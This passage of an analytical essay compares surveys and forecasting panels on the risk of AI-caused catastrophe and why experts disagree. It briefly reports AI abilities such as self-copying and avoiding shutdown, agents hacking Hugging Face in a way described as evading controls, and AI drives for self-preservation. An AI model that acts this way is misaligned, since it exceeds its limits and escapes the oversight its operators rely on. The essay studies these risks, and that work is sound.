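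The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the remaining gap this time. Misunderstanding is too, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

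Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what happens next:

- how long it will take AI to get far beyond people in every domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
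- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

When the organisers asked when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. So the sceptics also saw a serious risk, but expected it to develop slowly, and many found their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

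The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that when humans arrived on most continents, many of the large mammals there died out, so a less intelligent species has reason to fear a more intelligent one. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, who thought such arguments were a bad way to predict the future.

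Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about this last difference. One said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. Another replied that the concerned side needs a longer argument because it is predicting a break with the past, while a sceptic can just say that nothing like this has ever happened.

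The first reader has a good case for putting the risk well below 20%, but 0.12% requires near-certainty that the concerned group is wrong. Suppose a sceptic thinks the risk is 20% if the concerned group is right and zero otherwise. To arrive at 0.12%, he can give the group only a 0.6% chance of being right (0.006 × 20% = 0.12%), and it is hard to be 99.4% sure that 11 informed people are wrong about something with no precedent. Giving them even a 5% chance would put the risk at 1%.

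### Looking for a question that would settle it

The two groups also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theory but said they would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

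Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of opponents. In an invented example, a finding of dangerous abilities moves a concerned person from 20% to 30% and a sceptic from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptic's estimate is ten times higher, but the gap has grown from about 20 points to 29. If testers find nothing, the concerned person drops to 15% and the gap shrinks to about 15 points. The expected effect is small because the possible widening partly cancels the possible narrowing. The institute also notes that if one question could be expected to settle most of the dispute, people would probably disagree less already.

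Questions about AI's near-term effect on the economy were weak cruxes. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that some of the disagreement is social.

Since then, there have been demonstrations of the kind the sceptics asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which showed in practice that AI can evade controls. The hack did not meet the exact terms of the crux, which concerned what testers find about abilities such as self-copying, but sceptics who meant what they said in 2023 should have raised their estimates of the risk at least a little.

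### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in a September 2025 report, announced in its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

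| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

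The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but this may not mean that they understood AI better or that we should trust their 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%. They may have expected new technology of every kind to advance quickly. They also expected more progress in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

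Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction or other long-term risks, so the scores don't favour either side. Even a clear correlation would have been weak evidence about 2100. The four AI questions all measure how fast AI improves, and someone can predict that well and still be wrong about whether very capable AI would kill people. The questions are also far from independent, since one unexpectedly good generation of models could surprise a forecaster on all four.

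A more basic problem is that predicting "nothing will change" scores well in almost every period, including the years just before a catastrophe. A short test therefore favours people who expect little to happen, and it can't distinguish those who are right to expect this from those who have been lucky so far.

If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, the results give people who expected slower progress a reason to raise their estimates of the risk, and the superforecasters should raise theirs more. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

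*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* is more critical, arguing that a probability carries no authority by itself. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence. The paper argues that a government likewise owes people an explanation if it restricts their freedom because of a forecast. Arvind Narayanan, one of its two authors, advises the institute's current panel and thinks it extremely valuable, since he objects to forecasts of existential risk and not to forecasting in general.

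The accuracy results partly support him, because nobody has found a short-term test that identifies good forecasters of extinction. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to act as though the risk were high or low. The written reasons may help it more than the numbers, because officials can explain and defend a reason in public.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. It consists of more than 300 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, or waves, participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half of the variation in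 experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

That first report originally misstated one result as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that outcompetes any human software engineer, independently develops new cancer cures and does years of research in days or weeks. The team had asked what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" matched the world better than "moderate" or "slow".

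Those are different questions. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, and so would one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the first is sure that most of the panel will not choose "rapid". The best match of the three descriptions may also fit the world poorly. After readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid".

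The institute avoided the first of these problems when it asked about artificial general intelligence in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

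LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show that individuals have changed their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys cannot easily do. In that wave the institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

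Events have still moved faster than many of these forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI did so about 14 years before that date.

### The ninth wave: the risk of catastrophe

LEAP first asked about a global catastrophe in its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the forecasts under slow and rapid progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the other figures.

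| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The median superforecaster in LEAP reportedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, roughly half the experts' figure or less at each date. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts had given 12% by 2100 and superforecasters 2.13%. The superforecasters' figure has barely changed since then, while the experts' has more than halved. That drop does not show that experts have become less worried, because the tournament recruited people who study threats to humanity, while LEAP also recruits economists and leading computer scientists who may never have worked on such threats.

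The conditional forecasts show how much of a disagreement can come from expectations about the speed of progress. In a simplified example where progress is either slow or rapid, two forecasters accept every number in both rows, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other gives it 80%.

| Overall risk of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who gives rapid progress 5% | 0.13% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
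| Forecaster who gives rapid progress 80% | 0.82% | 4.2% | 8.4% |

The second forecaster's estimate of the risk by 2030 is more than six times the first's, and the estimate of the risk by 2100 is three and a half times as high.

Speed can't explain all of the disagreement. Two people who both accept these conditional forecasts can differ by at most a factor of five in their totals for 2100, because the forecasts range from 2% to 10%. The median estimates in the adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of more than 160. Speed doesn't seem to explain the gap between LEAP's groups either, since the superforecasters expect artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than the experts and still give a lower risk. They must be more confident that people will cope with it, or that killing 10% of humanity is hard.

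In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed 10% of humanity.

The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some gave AI a large share because they expected it to play a part in almost any future war or pandemic. Others thought wars and pandemics would remain serious dangers without it.

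### Questions that will have answers sooner

The ninth wave also covered less extreme events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, so they don't give low probabilities to every bad outcome. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

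Some of the forecasts can be checked within a few years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert predicts that reported losses will be $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts also gave about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

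Forecasters also predicted when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The institute decided this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A precise definition prevents arguments about who was right, but it can exclude an event very close to what forecasters had in mind.

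In September 2026, the institute began asking AI models similar questions. By then, models had matched superforecasters on its test of forecasting skill. The median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The medians are higher than LEAP's, though the human experts, unlike the models, answered before the events of that summer.

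Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how well this skill carries over to unusual ones, including conditional forecasts. The models' record on elections and prices, like the superforecasters', is weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts about 2100 will be.

### The MIT study of 272 specialists

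The international Delphi study by MIT and the University of Queensland produced much higher estimates for a much shorter period. Its organisers recruited people through direct invitations, recommendations, professional networks and a public form where anyone could nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years' work on AI risk or governance, or three substantial publications. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among them, along with academics, government policymakers and risk managers from large companies.

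In the first round, in September 2025, participants forecast the harm from each risk over the next five years by dividing 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, affordable precautions. Two more rounds followed in October and November, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three.

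Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain. The table shows the average probability they gave of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for misalignment and for the five risks that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks as most severe.

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
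|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | At least 5% |
| AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |

The MIT study's looser thresholds explain much of the difference between its 21.5% and LEAP's 0.3%, since even a power failure across several countries or a global loss of privacy reaches its top level. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it to $100 billion after a trial, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between the top two levels.

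LEAP's question about smaller disasters allows a fairer comparison, because it has the same $100 billion threshold and requires only 50 deaths. The median LEAP expert gave at most a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. The MIT participants gave a similar chance for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold of a million deaths is 20,000 times higher. They may have been thinking more of money, power cuts or lost freedoms than of deaths, or they may be more worried than LEAP's experts. Part of the gap may also arise because the MIT figures are means and LEAP's are medians.

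Adding the 24 probabilities together, or combining them as if the risks were independent, would give a misleading total because the MIT categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 risks of 10% each as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) reports that the researchers warn against calculating a single total. The University of Queensland (2026) nevertheless quotes one of them, Michael Noetel, as saying that experts see at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. That is defensible as a minimum, because the chance that at least one risk leads to catastrophe can't be lower than the chance that a particular one does.

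The organisers also asked all participants to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, but the experts who rated its severity ranked it twentieth. Some of the difference may be because only part of the panel rated severity. As in the UCL survey, people may also name a risk that they don't consider the most severe.

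## Differences by discipline, employer and country

Surveys and forecasting panels average the answers of people with very different training and jobs. A philosopher, an engineer at a software company and a professor of machine learning can all count as experts on AI, and each may have different reasons to be worried or calm. Comparing such groups might show whether people disagree because of what they know, whom they work for or where they come from. But these characteristics tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which matters.

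British and American computer scientists already disagreed about the risk in 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 of them. Among those who answered a question about intelligent machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial, according to Bostrom and Müller's account of earlier polls.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

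Bostrom and Müller wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 answered. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Answers | Extremely bad outcome, mean | Superintelligence within 30 years of such machines, median |
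|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 60% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 50% |

The paper describes this as a difference between "theoretical" groups, which gave the high answers, and "technical" ones. The label "theoretical" doesn't fit the people at the general intelligence conferences, who gave the highest answer, because the paper says elsewhere that the vast majority of them do technical work.

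They and the philosophers and theorists had also attended conferences that Bostrom and Müller organised or hosted, one of which was about the impacts and risks of general AI. People who travel to such a conference probably take the subject more seriously than the average member of a professional association. But many of the philosophers and theorists were critical of large claims about AI. As a group, they gave superintelligence about the same chance as the Greek researchers did, but put the risk of catastrophe three times as high.

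The conference-goers gave 115 of the 170 answers, so the overall mean of 18% mostly reflects their views. The Greek researchers and the highly cited authors together averaged about 7%, but there were only 55 of them, and changing two typical answers to 100% would have raised that average by more than three points.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. The respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

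Their answers reflected two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to think that advanced systems will develop drives for control and self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. LeCun and Soares disagree in much the same way.

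Field calls these two distinct world views, but the evidence for a clean split is weaker than the name suggests. The analysis shows that certain answers tend to go together, which would also happen if people were spread evenly between the two extremes. On the statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, the average answer was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.07. Two opposed camps near the ends of the scale would have produced a larger spread, so many people must have answered near the middle.

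At least a fifth of respondents also held views from both sides, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% could consistently believe both that colleagues who say 50% are overstating it and that 2% is high enough to work on.

The most widely quoted result is that only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that systems with almost any goal will tend to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on. The people least familiar with terms like this were also the least concerned. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

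Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Part of the link also comes from a handful of people. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from a single fellowship programme. All nine average ratings that Field gives for this group are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that it had seven members. Their average rating for the statement about turning AI off was 1.29, too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it. About 26 people in the sample knew the term "scalable oversight", and about four of them agreed with the statement. If all seven safety researchers knew the term, removing them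 leaves four out of 19, or 21%. That is still only half of 41%, but with so few people the remaining difference could be chance.

### Whether learning about the risk makes people worry

Even a strong correlation would not show which came first. Someone might become worried after reading about instrumental convergence, or might read about it because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues raise the same problem with their own data, noting that people may think a lot about the subject because they are already concerned.

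Field also ran an experiment in which participants rated the statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology: an essay by Stuart Russell, another by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither general intelligence nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after participants read the texts, but not by enough to rule out chance.

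This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. The 87 people were divided among four texts, so only about 22 read each one, and a group that small would reveal only a large effect. Reading an essay for five minutes is also different from knowing a field.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had far more respondents. The researchers reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about this "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts notes that the median for all respondents was also 5%. Among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", the median was 9%, according to Grace and colleagues.

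Researchers who have thought more about the subject do seem somewhat more worried, as Field found, but those who have thought less about it still give the catastrophe a 5% chance, without having studied the arguments for it. A sceptic could reply that an answer from someone who has barely thought about a question is worth little, and that 5% may just be what people write when they have no idea. That would be a reason to trust the more engaged researchers' 9% over the 5%, unless they began thinking about the subject because they were already worried.

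At a public event at Harvard University in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and Soares took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares 89 audience members' answers before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

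| How much people already knew about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Hearing the argument can evidently raise people's estimates, at least that same evening. The people who knew least changed their estimates most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. This fits Field's experiment reasonably well, since most of Field's readers were machine learning researchers who probably had settled opinions, while many in the Harvard audience were still forming theirs.

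The study has no control group and no follow-up to check whether the change lasted. The respondents had all chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and having just spent an hour listening to Soares, they may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", which makes high answers easier to give. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, so this was not a sample of experts.

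Before the Harvard talk, people who knew a lot about the topic gave about the same estimates as people who knew little, whereas in Field's survey the less familiar were less concerned. The difference may be due to who chose to attend. People who know nothing about AI risk and don't worry about it have little reason to spend an evening on it, so the unfamiliar people who came were probably already uneasy. After the talk, the people who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more, the reverse of Field's pattern.

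These results suggest that exposure to the argument raises concern among people who are new to it and open to it, but has little effect on people who have already made up their minds. They don't show that a sceptical researcher who read the safety literature carefully would be persuaded.

### People who chose the work because of the risk

People who work full time on the risk have read the most about it. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked their guests for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 guests who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

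The lowest answer among the 59 was 5%, the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The questions differ, since the meeting's organisers asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. But AI is the main reason these people are worried, and only a very pessimistic view of the other risks would explain such a large gap.

These 59 people had mostly concluded that the risk was serious before they took up the work. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for AI risk and arrive at estimates from zero to 60%, and the 50 most worried go on to careers in AI safety. A survey of those 50 would find a high median whether the true risk was 1% or 50%. Selection can also lower the estimates found among people who build AI, because a student who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may decide against building it. Researchers who publish at machine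 learning conferences are also a selected group, though probably a less extreme one.

The meeting's guests were also a selected group. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, and had given them memos by prominent members of that circle to read. The critic said it was misleading to present the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people with such views, but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many guests probably answered the poll before reading them.

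Even people this close to the subject interpreted the question differently. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another decided not to count a future run by AI as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. When asked where the field should put more resources, 73% of the group wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, while on average the group leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into work on takeover by misaligned AI.

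Their 25% is good evidence of what motivates people in AI safety. As an estimate of the risk, it comes from people who know the arguments well, but anyone who knew the arguments and rejected them was unlikely to be at the meeting.

### Experts in other subjects

People who study other threats to humanity are a useful comparison because they are used to thinking about disasters but have no professional stake in AI. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in nuclear war and biological risk put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 2%. The AI specialists said 3%, and 15 people who study existential risk in general said 4.75%.

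The three specialist groups' medians are close, given how few people took part. The 95% interval for the AI specialists' median ran from 0.5% to 10%, which easily includes the other two. On this evidence, specialising in AI doesn't make people much more or less worried than specialising in pandemics or nuclear weapons. The superforecasters gave a much lower figure, 0.38%, so whether someone studies catastrophes may matter more than which catastrophe they study. However, the organisers recruited specialists who already worked on threats to humanity, and a typical virologist might give a much lower answer.

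Within computer science, the differences also look small. In 2023, AI Impacts added four publication venues to its list, two of which covered a wider range of AI topics than the original machine learning conferences. The new respondents' predicted date for high-level machine intelligence was within about three months of the others', and their answers about existential risk were similar.

Grace and colleagues also cite two surveys of researchers in related fields. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where we will end up with AI, and 17% were pessimistic. The 72% is close to the 68% of AI Impacts respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. The linguistics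 result is harder to compare, because "plausible" is as vague here as in the Cybernews poll.

Philosophers can claim expertise on some parts of the argument, such as what it means for a machine to have goals. Bostrom and Müller counted 20 philosophers, 107 computer scientists and 14 psychologists or cognitive scientists among their 170 respondents, but divided the results by conference rather than discipline. Their closest figure to a philosophers' estimate is the 18% from the philosophy and theory conference, which included people from other disciplines and left out philosophers with no interest in AI.

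Some of the large studies include economists and social scientists, but their views are hard to separate from those of other respondents. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 combines economists' forecasts with those of computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists. The UCL survey reached social scientists who study the effects of AI, but its 3.4% for existential risk covers everyone who replied. The AI Impacts surveys reach economists only if they have published at one of six AI venues. We can't infer from these figures what economists or sociologists as a group believe, or whether they agree with computer scientists. An economist might doubt that companies would hand over control as quickly as the alarming scenarios require, or might think that competition would force them to.

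Evidence about the views of people who work on AI ethics comes mostly from essays and interviews. Coghlan's complaint that present harms are neglected is common. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint from critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. The critics list discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the neglected problems. Their argument is about priorities, so a person who makes it might put the chance of extinction at 0.01% or at 5%, and these essays rarely give a number. The critics who publish them are also not a random sample of ethicists, just as the guests at the February meeting were not a random sample of AI researchers.

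### Universities and companies

Researchers' answers could differ by employer for several reasons. People whose salary depends on AI may prefer to believe it is safe, or people who think it is unsafe may refuse to work for the companies that build it. Company staff may also know things about unreleased models that professors don't.

The surveys found little difference between people who work in universities and people who work elsewhere. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome in the question with five outcomes. People in industry gave a slightly higher probability to an extremely good outcome, 12.75% against 10% for academics. At the Harvard event, the 25 people from universities and the 64 from elsewhere gave similar answers before and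 after the event.

Field found small differences. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
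| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry staff were a little more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The sample included only about 14 people from industry, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. Safety researchers differed clearly from both groups on catastrophic risk, even though there were only about seven, which again suggests that choosing to work on safety matters more than the type of employer.

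Academia and industry may think differently despite their equal medians, because so many answers cluster on 5% and 10%. "Industry" also covers a bank's data scientists and chip designers as well as the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who train the most capable models. Coxon and Wang described much higher estimates among their colleagues. A median of 5% for the whole category doesn't show whether such estimates are common at a few companies or whether those colleagues are unusual even where they work.

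*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the answers of the Delphi study's 272 specialists only in aggregate, so readers can't tell whether people in companies, universities and government disagreed. This was done partly to limit the influence of any participant with a commercial interest. It is a reasonable precaution, but it also prevents readers from seeing whether participants with commercial interests gave lower estimates.

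### Where researchers studied

The clearest regional difference in the AI Impacts data is by where respondents took their first degree. In 2023, those educated in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, while those educated in Europe or North America gave 5%. The Asia-educated group also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace and colleagues note that in 2016 and 2022, too, respondents educated in Asia expected it significantly sooner than those educated in North America.

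The difference between the groups may be small even though one median is twice the other. About 47% of all respondents answered 10% or more, close to the 50% needed for a median of 10%. People educated in Asia made up roughly 39% of those whose region the team reports for its main forecasting question. If 51% of them and 44% of the others answered at least 10%, a gap of seven percentage points, the medians would be 10% and 5%, and the overall share would still be about 47%.

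The difference also disappears when the question changes. When asked about five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, people educated in Asia and people educated in North America both gave a median of 5% to "extremely bad". The Asian-educated group gave 15% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% for the North American-educated group, and 10% to an outcome that is bad on balance, compared with 15%. A survey with only this question would have suggested that researchers educated in Asia are more optimistic.

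A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing and has worked in California for twenty years counts as Asian-educated, as does one who never left Tokyo. The Asian category also combines China, Japan and India, just as the European one combines Germany and Greece, so it can't show whether Chinese researchers differ from Japanese ones. The Greek association in Bostrom and Müller's poll is a rare example of a group from one country, but it consists of 26 people who answered more than a decade ago. Comparing their answers with those of the Swedish newspaper's 50 experts or the five Australians would mostly reflect differences in the questions each group was asked.

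Nationality, age, field and employer can also overlap, so a difference that seems to come from one may come from another. Suppose that in every country 60% of younger researchers and 40% of older ones put the risk at 10% or more. If four out of five researchers in a country are young, 56% of them all will answer 10% or more, and the median will be at least 10%. If only one in five is young, the share will be 44%, and the median will be below 10%. A newspaper could report that researchers in the first country are more worried about AI, although the difference is due entirely to age.

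Career stage seems to matter a little. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field did. If the researchers educated in Asia were younger on average, that would push their estimates up, but it probably couldn't explain the whole difference between regions, because the age gap would have to be very wide. Highly cited researchers differed even less from respondents as a whole. Of those with more than 10,000 citations, 56.3% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

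Employer and specialism seem even less likely to explain the differences between regions. Academics and industry staff had the same median, so having more industry researchers should not change a region's median much. People from different AI conferences also gave similar answers. The link between expecting powerful AI sooner and expecting an extremely bad outcome doesn't look strong either, because the median for such an outcome stayed the same in 2023 when the expected date moved much earlier. Timing is still a more natural explanation than employer or specialism, since people who expect powerful AI sooner may also think there is less time to make it safe.

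The published comparisons cover one characteristic at a time. Separating the effects of these characteristics would require comparing researchers of similar age, field and employer who studied in different regions. The anonymised answers from the 2023 survey are public, so anyone could begin this analysis, but dividing about 2,700 people by region, career stage, field and employer would leave few in each group.

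## How the wording of a question changes the answer

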